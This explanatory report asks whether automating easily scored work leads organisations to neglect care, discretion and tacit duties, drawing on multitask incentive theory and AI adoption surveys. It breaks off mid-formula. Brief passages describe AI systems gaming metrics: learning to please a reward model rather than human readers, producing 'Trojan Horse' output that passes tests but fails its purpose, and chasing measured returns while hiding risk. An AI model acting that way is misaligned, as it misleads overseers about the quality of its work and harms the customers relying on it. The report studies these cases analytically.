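# Whether automating only measurable work leads organisations to neglect what is hard to measure

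## What is hard-to-measure work, and what exactly is being claimed about it?

Hard-to-measure work has value to an organisation but leaves little record of how well anyone did it. Examples include a nurse noticing that a patient is frightened and an engineer talking a colleague out of a bad design. Most jobs mix it with work that is easy to score, such as answering calls or processing invoices. The worry is that if firms hand the easily scored part to AI systems, the rest will decline because nobody's results depend on it.

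The worry is older than AI. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, about organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) later gave the idea a mathematical form, now known as the multitask problem, in which rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from the parts that earn no reward.

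In a recent version of the claim about AI, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will take over any labour a metric can capture, however skilled or prestigious it used to be. They argue that measured activity will then rise while costs that no metric shows build up. This is a forecast about firms from a theoretical model, not yet an empirical finding.

### Measured and unmeasured work

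Measured work is any task, or aspect of a task, whose results an organisation records and uses to judge performance. Unmeasured work also has value, but the organisation does not record its results, or records them too poorly to judge performance.

On this definition, the line between measurable and hard-to-measure work depends on what an organisation actually does. Catalini and colleagues draw it slightly differently, by asking whether anyone can successfully measure the task yet. They say this may not be possible because of extreme difficulty, prohibitive cost, privacy or regulation. Of these, only difficulty comes from the work itself. For example, a firm could record every phone call and have software score its warmth, but warmth stays unmeasured for now if the firm finds that too expensive or the law forbids it.

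Work can be neglected even when it is recorded. *Multitasking at work*, a research review from IZA World of Labor, reports that after the American agency that certifies nursing homes began publishing only some of its inspection results, quality improved on the published measures and deteriorated significantly on the unpublished ones, which inspectors still tracked. The data could not show whether residents were worse off overall.

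A hypothetical support desk has ten staff who together work 400 hours a week. They spend 200 of those hours closing tickets, which are numbered customer requests, and the firm counts every ticket. They spend the other 200 hours calming distressed customers, bending rules sensibly, warning engineers of faults and helping new colleagues, none of which the firm counts.

Calming a distressed customer is an example of care, which means attending to what a person or thing actually needs beyond what the recorded task requires. When a widow rings to close her husband's account, the form takes four minutes, but the worker stays on the line for twenty to calm her. People can also care for objects. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider production workers who look after the machines they use as well as making parts.

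Discretion is the authority to depart from the standard procedure when a case calls for it. For example, a desk worker might waive the standard late fee for a customer who was in hospital on the due date. Some occupations consist largely of decisions like this. IZA World of Labor lists managers, software engineers, lawyers and physicians among the people whose tasks nobody can fully specify in advance.

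Another kind of hard-to-measure work is tacit duties, which others rely on a job holder to do although no job description or metric mentions them. For example, when three callers in one morning describe the same odd error, somebody on the desk messages the engineers. An international law firm described in the same review discovered how much it depended on such duties after paying its partners solely for billable hours. The pay plan gave partners no reason to train and mentor associates, or even to attend the firm's meetings.

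### Four ways a result can escape measurement

People can mean different things when they say a result "can't be measured", and a remedy for one problem may be useless for another.

Some results of work go unseen. A customer gets a curt but correct answer, says nothing and moves to a competitor, and the desk's records show a closed ticket. A tired worker doesn't bother to pass on a warning, and the engineers never learn of it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written as background to that year's economics prize, treats the employer's side of this problem as the classic case, in which the employer cannot observe what the worker does and has to infer it from an outcome that luck also affects.

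Other results are obvious to the people who work together but impossible to prove to an outsider. The supervisor knows who on the desk is good with upset callers, but would struggle to prove it in court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) model this situation in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. In their model, the firm and the worker both see the worker's contribution, but it is too complex and subtle for a third party to verify. The firm can promise a bonus for the contribution, but no court will enforce the promise. The firm will keep the promise only while its reputation for keeping its word is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it.

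Firms routinely rely on judgement to assess work. Baker and colleagues report that investment banks assess bankers partly on how they train younger associates. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment famous for paying by the piece, based half of a worker's pay in a typical year on management's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. So work whose quality nobody can prove need not be neglected, but someone needs time to assess it. Catalini and colleagues think AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little human direction, will cause trouble here because verification, or checking whether finished work is what the firm wanted, takes human time. A manager can check the work of one agent but not of a hundred running at once.

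A firm may also have a measure that is mostly noise. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), uses a firm's reputation as the example. The firm can ask customers what they think, but unhappy customers are more likely to respond than happy ones, some have just had a bad day, and important customers may have no time to reply. A desk worker with poor ratings this month may have been rude, or may have had a run of callers who were already angry when they called. Collecting more replies will average out the bad days but won't correct the bias from angry people replying more.

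Finally, some results can be measured, but only years after the work is done. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a manager whose bonus depends on short-term earnings and who therefore gives up profitable investments that would pay off far in the future. On the support desk, an hour spent helping a new colleague shows results only when that colleague can handle the worst cases alone, and the helper may have left by then. A firm can in principle delay pay until the results are known, and Holmström favours making executives wait longer before they can sell their shares. A firm seems less likely to hold back a support worker's wages for two years.

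AI can make some hard-to-measure work easier to measure. Software that transcribes every call, for example, lets a manager see what nobody saw before, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI to keep expanding what organisations can measure. AI is much less helpful for measuring results that take two years to appear.

### Principals, workers and proxies

An employer that cannot measure what it wants usually measures something close to it. Economists call that measure a proxy, as when the desk's ticket count stands in for well-served customers. They call the party that wants the work done and sets the terms, usually the firm, the principal. The person the principal pays is the "agent" in the economic literature, but this report says "worker" because "agent" is now easily confused with software.

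Incentive strength is how much a worker's reward rises with measured performance. In the simplest contract, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences writes as

t = f + kπ,

the payment t is a fixed sum f plus k times the observed result π, and k is the incentive strength. A support worker on a flat $800 a week has k = 0. One on $600 plus $2 a ticket has k = 2 and will care a good deal more about tickets. Money is only the easiest case to write down. A better chance of promotion, or of surviving the next round of layoffs, works in the same way.

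The ticket count has the fault that Holmström calls misalignment. It rises when workers do what the firm wants, but also when they close a ticket before the customer's problem has gone away. Counting more carefully would not help, because that corrects noise, a different fault, and the count has none.

A proxy can be misaligned even when it is right on average. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, the link between effort and the proxy changes from day to day, and only the worker knows which sort of day it is. On some days, hard work raises both the proxy and the worker's real contribution. On others it raises only the contribution, and on others a little effort raises the proxy and achieves nothing else. On the support desk, a morning of password resets adds more to the ticket count than the morning after an outage, when frightened callers each need half an hour. A worker who tries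 to maximise the count will save their energy for the password resets, even if tickets and good service go together over the year as a whole.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that automating measurable work leads organisations to neglect the rest is really several claims in a row:

1. Firms automate where results are easy to score.
2. Unmeasured work then falls, in amount or in quality.
3. The automation causes the fall.
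4. The fall spreads through the organisation, and nobody corrects it.

Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Firms may choose what to automate based on the size of the wage bill or what the software does well, with little regard for how easily the work can be scored. Unmeasured work may hold steady or grow if staff have fewer tickets to close and more time to talk to callers.

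If it does fall, the firm may also have cut the desk's budget that quarter, which could be the cause. Research on pay has long had this difficulty. According to IZA World of Labor, a firm that introduces a new pay plan may also change its training, recruiting or reporting lines, and an outsider cannot then tell which change affected performance. Researchers usually deal with this by tracking, over the same period, a similar group that did not get the new plan. Studies of automation need a comparison group too.

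Firms do sometimes correct themselves. The law firm that had paid only for billable hours cut the commission on them and added a bonus for work such as mentoring, after which its partners' non-billable hours rose significantly. The full claim therefore holds only if a firm fails to notice the loss, or notices it and does not correct it.

Leaving hard-to-measure work alone is not always a mistake. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks foolish may be a sensible way to do so. Their argument has force even if it does not hold in every case. If a help desk spends fewer hours soothing callers, its managers may have knowingly decided that those hours cost more than they were worth. Neglect here means losing something worth more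 than it would have cost to keep.

### Where the loss could happen

The loss could occur inside the automated task. For example, an AI agent answers a question about refunds correctly and closes the ticket. A person might have noticed that the customer had already asked the same thing twice that week and was plainly confused, but the ticket count would be the same.

Neglect could occur in the work that people keep. Once AI agents close the tickets, the desk has 200 hours of freed time, meaning working hours that a task no longer needs because a machine does it. The firm may leave those hours with the staff, cut them, or fill them with a new countable duty, which could leave even less time for the unmeasured work.

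Or it could occur elsewhere in the organisation. The engineers may hear of fewer faults, because nobody on the desk now reads the routine complaints where faults first show up. New staff may lose the easy cases on which they used to learn. Catalini and colleagues put great weight on this last possibility. They argue that expertise builds up through routine work, so a firm that automates its junior tasks may later run short of people who can tell good output from bad.

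They also cite an experiment by Ju and Aral in which people who worked with an AI partner sent 18% fewer social and emotional messages than people in all-human teams, while output per worker rose by half. Informal contact is one way new colleagues learn, so the drop could matter. But a software partner doesn't need encouragement or small talk, so some of the missing messages may have had no value in that setting. The figure shows that an unmeasured activity fell, but not whether anything useful was lost.

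Evidence about one of these places is of little use for judging the others. For example, a firm's AI agent might be more patient with customers than its staff were, while the engineers go uninformed.

### Compared with what?

An automated workplace should be compared with real workplaces rather than an ideal one, because organisations neglected unmeasured work long before they had AI. Wells Fargo, an American bank known for its customer service, pressed its branch managers to sell more products and measured their performance daily. Some of them opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By Holmström's figures, the empty accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties, besides doing enormous damage to its reputation. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case at Sears, where car mechanics earned more when customers authorised more repairs, and misled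 customers into paying for unnecessary ones.

The right comparison is therefore with the same organisation, over the same period, without the AI. Suppose the support desk spent 200 hours a week on unmeasured work last year, brought in AI agents, and now spends 170. If a hiring freeze would have cut the figure to 150 without the AI, automation has added 20 hours, even though the total fell by 30. No real desk would have these numbers, because nobody records them. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as complaints and staff turnover, or observe the work themselves.

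*The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American policy group EIG, suggests that the tasks left to people may be the bottlenecks that determine how good a service is, and that they can become more valuable as the tasks around them are automated. If so, automation gives a firm more reason to look after these tasks, though the firm still has to recognise this.

The same test applies within the automated task. If an AI agent closes a confused customer's ticket too soon, the right comparison is with the person who used to do the job. That person had a ticket count to keep up and may well have closed the ticket just as fast.

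## Do firms really put AI where results are easiest to score?

The claim first assumes that firms automate work where results are easy to score. Economists used to separate work that could be automated from work that couldn't by whether it followed rules. The focus on scoring began as a correction to that view.

### From rules to scores

For most of the history of computing, programmers had to spell out every step a machine should take. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane built an influential theory of the labour market on that fact. As Catalini and colleagues summarise it, computers can take over routine tasks because these follow rules that someone can write down, while other tasks stay with people. Routine tasks in this sense can still require skill. Working out payroll tax is routine and driving a van through a busy town was not, although more people can drive than can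 do payroll.

Autor later connected the limit to tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out in 1966 that people know how to do many things they cannot explain. For example, a support worker can hear within seconds that a caller is close to tears, but could not write instructions for recognising it. Autor also argued in 2015 that the limit moves as technology improves.

Machine learning greatly widened the range of tasks that can be automated, because a system can learn a task without being given the rules. It can learn from examples of the task done well, or from a score that separates good attempts from bad ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu used this point in a 2025 forecast that Catalini and colleagues discuss. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, then cut that to below 0.53% because some tasks depend heavily on context and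 offer no objective measure of success to learn from. The forecast may prove far too low, but it assumes that AI will contribute less where success is hard to measure.

Scores are especially valuable in reinforcement learning, where an AI system attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. For programming, the checker can be a set of automatic tests that run the code and determine whether it works. Suppose a test run costs a hundredth of a cent, while a trained reader charges $2 to grade a letter of condolence. Scoring a million attempts would then cost $100 with the tests and $2 million with the readers, and the readers will often disagree. Developers can train another model to imitate the readers, which is cheaper, but the AI may then learn to write letters that this model scores highly and the readers would not.

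AI tends to improve fastest where results are easy to check. An early sign came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real software faults and automatic tests check the repairs. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that accuracy rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year. Those figures are old now, and they don't show how much AI improved at work that can't be tested automatically, such as writing a condolence letter.

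### Who needs the score?

A firm that has never measured tact can still buy software that writes tactful letters. The developer needs scores to train the system, but the firm does not need them to buy it. Models also learn a great deal from ordinary human writing, including how tactful people phrase bad news.

The firm does need some way to supervise the work, but it need not be a score. A support worker who asks an AI system for a draft reply can read it in twenty seconds and see whether it is good enough. Nobody records the quality of the draft, so it counts as unmeasured work, but it is quick to check. Arguments about AI and measurement often confuse whether work is measured with whether it is easy to check.

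Whoever approves the budget may also want a figure, which would probably favour measured work, because "tickets closed per dollar" is easier to put in a purchase request than "customers who felt looked after". Still, plenty of firms seem to have bought AI without firm proof of a return. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) highlighted a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Two of the study's five authors were academics whom OpenAI had paid. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which used US Census Bureau data, did find that firms using AI more broadly performed better commercially, though successful firms may simply have more money to spend on it.

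### Two costs and four zones

Catalini and colleagues turn the relation between automation and checking into a model with two costs for every task. One is the cost of having AI do the task, which they compare with the human wage, w. The other is the cost of having a person verify the result, which they compare with B, the most that anyone is willing to spend on checking. In the simpler version of the model the two costs are

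c_A(i) = i / K

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here i is a task's place on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is hardest for a machine. K combines computing power with recorded knowledge, t is how long it takes for the truth about the work to become known, and S is the checker's experience.

Doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. Nothing lowers the cost of checking in the same way, because experience builds up slowly and the waiting time depends on the task. A coding error can show up in milliseconds, but a bad venture investment takes years to show. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, reasoning that the checker stays answerable until the result is known. Experience shortens the effective wait, since an expert can often predict the result. It also raises the expert's wage, and if the wage rises faster than the expert's speed, expert checking becomes more expensive.

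The next step is to add up tasks. The share that AI can do for less than the wage is m_A, and the share that people can afford to verify is m_H. The "measurability gap" is the difference:

Δm = m_A − m_H

A firm might have ten tasks of equal size. AI is cheaper than staff for six of them, and the firm can afford to check five, but only four meet both conditions. The gap is then 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, even though two tasks, a fifth of the total, are cheaper to automate but too expensive to check. The gap understates this share because it also subtracts the one task that the firm can afford to check but AI cannot yet do more cheaply than staff. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure. As K grows without limit, AI becomes cheaper than staff for every task, and the gap equals the share of work that nobody can afford to verify.

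The two thresholds divide all work into four zones. The examples below come from the imaginary support desk and its firm.

| Zone | AI cheaper than staff? | Affordable to check? | Tasks out of ten | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 4 | Resetting a password: the customer can log in or can't |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 2 | Advising a family how much insurance to buy: a mistake may stay hidden for years |
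| Human artisan | No | Yes | 1 | Repairing a router in a customer's home: the connection works again |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 3 | Rebuilding trust between two teams after a quarrel |

Catalini and colleagues place protein folding and mathematical proofs among the easiest tasks to verify, and corporate strategy and venture capital among the hardest. In those two fields, an AI agent can produce persuasive plans and good quarterly figures long before anyone learns whether the decisions were sound.

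### The cost of unverified output

The model's main warning concerns the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues write the harm from unverified output as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

where L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ, or alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the agents pursue what people want. Suppose the firm's six automated tasks amount to 600 hours of work a week. People can check four of the six, which leaves 200 hours unverified. If τ is 0.9, the harmful part comes to 20 hours. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves something out, because an agent with perfect alignment adds nothing to X even if it makes honest mistakes.

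Catalini and colleagues use X for output that passes its tests and meets its targets but fails the purpose behind them, and they call it a "Trojan Horse" externality. One of their examples is a teaching system that raises students' satisfaction by giving them answers. Producing such output uses real resources, which their model subtracts from what society could have consumed or invested.

A firm keeps the savings from automation, but customers and other firms may bear much of the damage, a cost economists call an externality. In the model, a firm spends as little as possible on verification unless the law or its insurer makes it pay for failures. Firms also underspend because checking produces tools and lessons that their competitors can use for free.

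### Must people do the checking?

The model depends on verification staying slow and human while automation gets cheaper. Part of this is true by definition. When a check becomes automatic, as when a programmer writes a test for a piece of code, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it from human verification to execution, so whatever verification is left needs people. The model does not settle how much is left or how fast it shrinks, which is what matters in practice. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms assemble work from AI agents, distinguishes checking that is expensive because it takes professional judgement and knowledge of the context from checking that is expensive only because nobody has invested in the tools. The cost of the second kind should fall.

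Firms can also have AI check AI. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking then falls with the cost of computing, but they add a heavy penalty because a checker built like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. They assume this penalty and don't estimate its size. It seems reasonable when two copies of one AI model read the same text, but much too pessimistic when the checker has independent evidence, such as a bank record that shows whether a refund arrived.

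Sampling is another way to save human time. A manager who reads 400 randomly chosen replies can estimate an error rate of around 5% to within about two percentage points, whether the agents wrote ten thousand replies or ten million. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to resort to sampling, and they count it as a fall in the verified share of the work. The share does fall, but the manager still knows as much about the average reply as before. Sampling fails with rare disasters, because a fault that occurs once in ten thousand replies will probably not appear among the 400, however much harm it does.

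The strongest reason for doubt is that the model counts human and AI work differently. Catalini and colleagues count an hour of human work on measurable tasks in full, whether or not anyone verifies it, but count agents' work only if people can verify it. Organisations have always relied on strategists and advisers whose work nobody could properly check, so unverified AI output should be compared with unverified human work. AI may still do worse, because one AI model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases, while a hundred advisers will make different mistakes.

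### Three incompatible predictions

Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025) made the simple version of the claim in *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*. Wu was still presenting it at a Californian town hall in July 2026, in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026).

On that account, hard-to-measure work stays with people. The runaway risk zone contradicts this, because firms there automate work whose results are too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues can reconcile the two only by separating what a machine can measure and optimise from what a person can verify. For example, an agent that runs an investment fund can optimise its measured returns every day, though its owners may not know whether it is taking a ruinous risk.

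*Redrawing the AI Map* makes a third prediction, that high verification costs hold back adoption. A firm that must defend its decisions to a court or a client gains little from cheap output that it cannot defend. If this is right, firms will be slow to use AI in the runaway risk zone, and those that do will mostly be ones that nobody holds to account.

### Where the AI is

Official American figures don't fit well with the idea that firms put AI where results are easiest to score. In the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Bonney and colleagues report that 52% of these firms used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Units made in a factory and parcels shipped from a warehouse are easy to count, whereas it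 can take years to tell whether a strategy has worked. However, only about 10% of the businesses in the sample responded, and "using AI in strategy" may only mean that a manager asked a chatbot to summarise a market.

Workers describe a similar pattern. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. Among those who read documents for technical information, 61% used AI for that task. Among those who developed marketing plans or strategies, 55% did. Nobody reported using it to record service and repair work or to arrange deliveries, although both are easy to check. Some of these figures may rest on as few as twenty answers.

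Much of the difference comes from what the technology can do. Generative AI handles text and data well but cannot take a blood sample, which has little to do with how easily the work is scored. Clerical work is a better test because it happens on a screen and usually leaves a clear record. Yet Bick and colleagues found that clerical workers used AI less than forecasts of its abilities implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Use exceeded the forecasts in jobs with a lot of autonomy, where workers face fewer barriers and have more reason to produce more. Employers usually find such jobs hard to monitor, so some AI is probably going first to people whose work is poorly measured.

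Bick and colleagues also suggest that responsibility and liability may limit the use of AI in care and safety work. That would support the third prediction, but much of this work is also physical, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

The old idea that automation goes to routine work is no better a guide to where people use AI. In an analysis of tasks that people brought to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the most heavily used tenth of tasks scored 2.9 for routine and 7.1 for creativity. The least used tenth scored 6.2 for routine and 2.8 for creativity, according to PPC Land's *Only 5% of tasks explain why marketers really use AI*. A language model assigned these scores, as PPC Land's *Just 5% of work tasks drive 59% of AI use in marketing* reports. The results of creative work are not always hard to score, since even a highly original program can pass or fail its tests.

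### Helping with work and taking it over

All this evidence mixes AI that helps workers do a task with AI that takes the task over, and the claim concerns the second kind. A worker who asks for a draft and then rewrites it, for example, has kept the task. In the Census data, 66% of AI-using firms said that AI only augmented their workers' tasks. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced a small number.

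The work firms hand over to AI is easier to see in API use, where a company's own software calls an AI model without anyone typing into a chat window. In September 2025 Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about half of use in its chat product. API use leaned towards coding and office administration, and chat use towards education and writing.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic and 19% of chat by February 2026. Automated customer service, such as help with billing, was common in the API data, and sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share in three months. All of these have results that can be counted, such as bills settled, replies received and money made. This is the best support for the first step of the claim, but it should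 be read cautiously. The automated share of API use had fallen sharply since the previous round, according to the same report. Bick and colleagues also warn that software which sorts AI conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation and puts too many conversations into a few generic categories, which makes use look more concentrated than it is.

Firms' early adoption of AI agents also fits the claim. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), agents took hold first in software engineering, where automatic tests catch many errors. Since February 2026, though, the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, has grown 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such multiples are easy to reach from a small base, but they show agents spreading into work where mistakes can stay hidden. A weak contract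 clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later, and a bad hire may take a year to show. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* describes a general move "from assistance to execution". If that move continues in law and recruiting, firms will be entering something close to the runaway risk zone, unless a lawyer still reads every clause.

### Writing, advice and comfort

Heavy use of AI for writing counts against the idea that firms automate what they record, since few firms score prose. But it fits the idea that people use AI where they can check the output quickly, because a reader can often judge a draft in seconds. In the Census data, writing or editing was the most common use of generative AI by workers, at 85%. TechInformed reports that in an OpenAI study of ChatGPT in business, more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing with it in a given week, and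 large shares used it for research, planning and legal work.

Advice is harder to check than code, and people ask for a lot of it. Explanations made up 17% of Claude conversations in spring 2026 and guidance another 11%, while code and technical work made up about a sixth, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). However, more than 80% of the guidance conversations were personal, and requests for emotional support rose at weekends, when most people were not at work. People do use AI for things that nobody scores, but their personal use does not show what employers choose to automate.

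Anthropic's figures on delegation are more relevant to firms. Users left the fewest decisions to Claude in calculations and translations, and the most in making things like websites, games and presentations, where many results might be acceptable. Some of this is inevitable, because a sum leaves nothing to decide. The choice of product also mattered. People who wrote a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat products typically went through 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical session in Claude Code, its tool for longer independent tasks, had a single human instruction. The person may still read the finished article carefully, but no longer takes part in each decision.

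### How far the first step holds

The claim that firms automate work where results are easy to score is about half right. It describes fairly well the work that companies have handed over to AI completely, which began with code and includes a good deal of billing and sales. It is a poor description of where firms use AI overall. They tend to use it for work done in words or data on a screen, especially where someone can see at a glance whether the result is good enough, and plenty of that work isn't covered by any performance measure.

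This conclusion is provisional, because none of these surveys asked whether the employer records the results of each task and judges people by them. Without that information, nobody can separate the effect of scoring from the effects of wages, privacy rules and what the software does well.

The mixed result also means that care and discretion could suffer in two ways. People may keep the unmeasured work but neglect it once AI has taken over the measured tasks, which was the original worry. Or firms may give AI the unmeasured work too, with no record of how well anyone did it before.

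## Why would rewarding measured work reduce unmeasured work?

The second step of the claim, that unmeasured work falls, rests mainly on the multitask model. The model has no machines, and one worker does both the measured and the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom built it to explain why many workers earn a fixed wage even when their results can be measured well and they respond to money. Earlier theory implied that firms should pay such workers for results.

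One of their main examples was a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils on the test material and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model both sides can be right, because a reward makes people work harder and also shifts their effort towards the part of the job that earns it.

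### The model step by step

Suppose a support-desk worker divides their effort between closing tickets (t1) and calming callers (t2). The firm counts closed tickets, with some error, but has no measure of how well the worker calms callers. It pays a fixed sum plus a rate (a), the incentive strength, for each unit of measured ticket effort.

B is the value of the two efforts to the firm, and C is the worker's tiredness and boredom minus any enjoyment, so C can be negative. In this model people like some work, whereas in most earlier models they disliked all of it. A worker on a flat wage will therefore still close tickets and calm callers until doing more becomes a chore.

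Subscripts show the effect of a little more effort. B1 is the value to the firm of another unit of effort on tickets, and C1 is the strain it adds for the worker. B2 and C2 are the same for callers. C11 and C22 show how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C12 shows how much more tiring one task becomes when the worker puts more effort into the other. If C12 is positive, the tasks compete, as when rushing through tickets all morning leaves the worker with less patience for a frightened caller.

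The worker keeps adding ticket effort until the burden of the next unit equals the pay for it, so C1 = a. Calming callers earns nothing extra, so the worker does it only until the next unit would be a burden, where C2 = 0. If the firm then raises a, the worker closes more tickets, which makes each caller more tiring to deal with, so the worker does less for callers without having become greedier or lazier.

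The firm foresees all this and chooses the rate that gives itself and the worker the largest combined gain:

B − C − ½·r·a²·s²

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk and s² is the noise in the ticket count. The last term is the burden of having pay that depends partly on luck. The firm takes the worker's burdens into account because it has to pay for them, since nobody accepts a tiring or risky job without a higher fixed sum. The best rate is then

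a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The worker gives up C12/C22 units of caller effort for each extra unit of ticket effort. Multiplying this ratio by B2 gives the value of what the callers lose. The numerator is therefore the value of another unit of ticket effort minus this loss.

The denominator lowers the rate when the count is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The expression in round brackets measures how hard it is to get more ticket effort out of the worker. The harder it is, the less the firm gains by exposing the worker to risk. If the worker doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the denominator is 1, so the rate equals the numerator.

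### An example with numbers

Take a worker who doesn't mind risk and whose cost of effort is

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2 − 3(t1 + t2)

The squared terms make each task more tiring as the worker does more of it, and the term ½t1t2 makes each task more tiring as the worker does more of the other. The last term represents the worker's liking for the job. Setting C1 = a and C2 = 0 gives t1 = 2 + 4a/3 and t2 = 2 − 2a/3. In the table, ticket effort is worth 2 per unit (B1 = 2), and the last two columns show the combined gain when caller effort is worth 2 or 4 per unit.

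| Rate a | Ticket effort t1 | Caller effort t2 | Gain if B2 = 2 | Gain if B2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 14.67 | 17.33 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 14 | 15.33 |

Each extra unit of effort on tickets displaces half a unit of effort on callers. If a unit of either is worth 2 to the firm, the firm gains 2 and loses 1 from each extra unit of ticket effort, so the best rate is 1. If a unit of caller effort is worth 4 instead, the firm gains 2 and loses 2. A flat wage is then best, because the two efforts together are worth 12 whatever the rate, and a higher rate only makes the worker more tired.

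Noise lowers the best rate further if the worker minds risk. When r·s² is 4/3, the denominator doubles to 2 and the best rate in the first case falls from 1 to ½.

If caller effort were worth 6 a unit, the formula would give a rate of −1, so the firm would fine workers for closing tickets. This would be foolish if workers could lower the count without effort, for instance by leaving solved tickets open. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this possibility to show that a firm may do best not to reward a useful task even when it can measure that task perfectly.

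When tasks compete, the best rate for the measured task in the 1991 model is below that task's own value. In the example, the firm pays 1 or nothing for effort worth 2. Later writers sometimes reverse this result. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026), a paper on work shared between people and AI, describes the model as showing that the best contract weights easily measured tasks more heavily than their importance warrants. That is true in one sense, since a task with no measure gets no weight.

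### Why a builder gets a flat fee

Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. The omission is similarly puzzling because such a clause would be easy to write, and commercial construction contracts often have one.

They explain the difference by what else the homeowner wants from the builder, which is courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The homeowner can't measure any of these. Suppose the job is worthless if the builder neglects these entirely, an hour's work is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes to, and the builder is happy to work eight hours a day for a flat fee. The builder then doesn't mind how the eight hours are divided between speed and care, and will follow the homeowner's wishes.

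If the contract adds a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays a little more than an hour spent on care and is no more tiring, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed would make the builder ignore the deadline. The best contract therefore has no incentives, however accurately the calendar records the finishing date, and even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This is the paper's first proposition, and it shows that a firm can have good reason not to base pay on an accurate measure.

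The result is extreme because it depends on extreme assumptions. Few jobs lose all their value when workers stop taking care, and most people welcome a change after hours on one task. In the numerical example, the tasks compete less strongly for effort, so effort shifts gradually and some incentive pay is often worthwhile. The evidence from building contracts is also weaker than it looks, because it has more than one explanation. Commercial buyers may use deadline bonuses because they can check the quality of standardised buildings, as the theory implies. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that homeowners avoid these bonuses because they keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

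### A precise count of the wrong thing

The numerical example leaves out misaligned measures, such as a ticket count that also rises when staff close tickets too soon. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, George Baker (1992) analysed pay that depends on a measure other than what the firm wants. Such pay generally falls short of the ideal, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. How far short depends on how the measure relates to the firm's objective.

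Holmström gives a simple version in which the count rises equally with useful effort and with manipulation, but the firm values only the useful effort. Suppose each kind of effort costs the worker half its square. If the firm pays 1 per unit counted, the worker supplies one unit of each. The useful unit is worth 1 and the two units together cost 1, so there is no gain. The best rate is ½, which produces a gain of ¼. If the count rose only with useful effort, the firm could pay the full rate of 1 and gain ½. Misalignment therefore halves the possible gain, even though the count contains no error.

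A noisy measure can therefore be a better basis for pay than a precise one. The desk could record whether customers call again within a week. Repeat calls are a noisy measure of good service because people also call again about unrelated things, but closing tickets early leads to more of them. The ticket count is exact, but staff can raise it by closing tickets early. Holmström adds that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, and that these are often too narrow to reward strongly.

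### What the result depends on

Rewarding closed tickets reduces care for callers only if the two tasks compete. Sometimes measured work helps with unmeasured work. For example, a worker who closes many tickets sees more odd errors and may find it easier to write a useful warning to the engineers. In that case C12 is negative, and the formula gives a higher rate.

To see the reversal, change the cost of effort to

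C = ½t1² + ½t2² − ½t1t2 − (t1 + t2)

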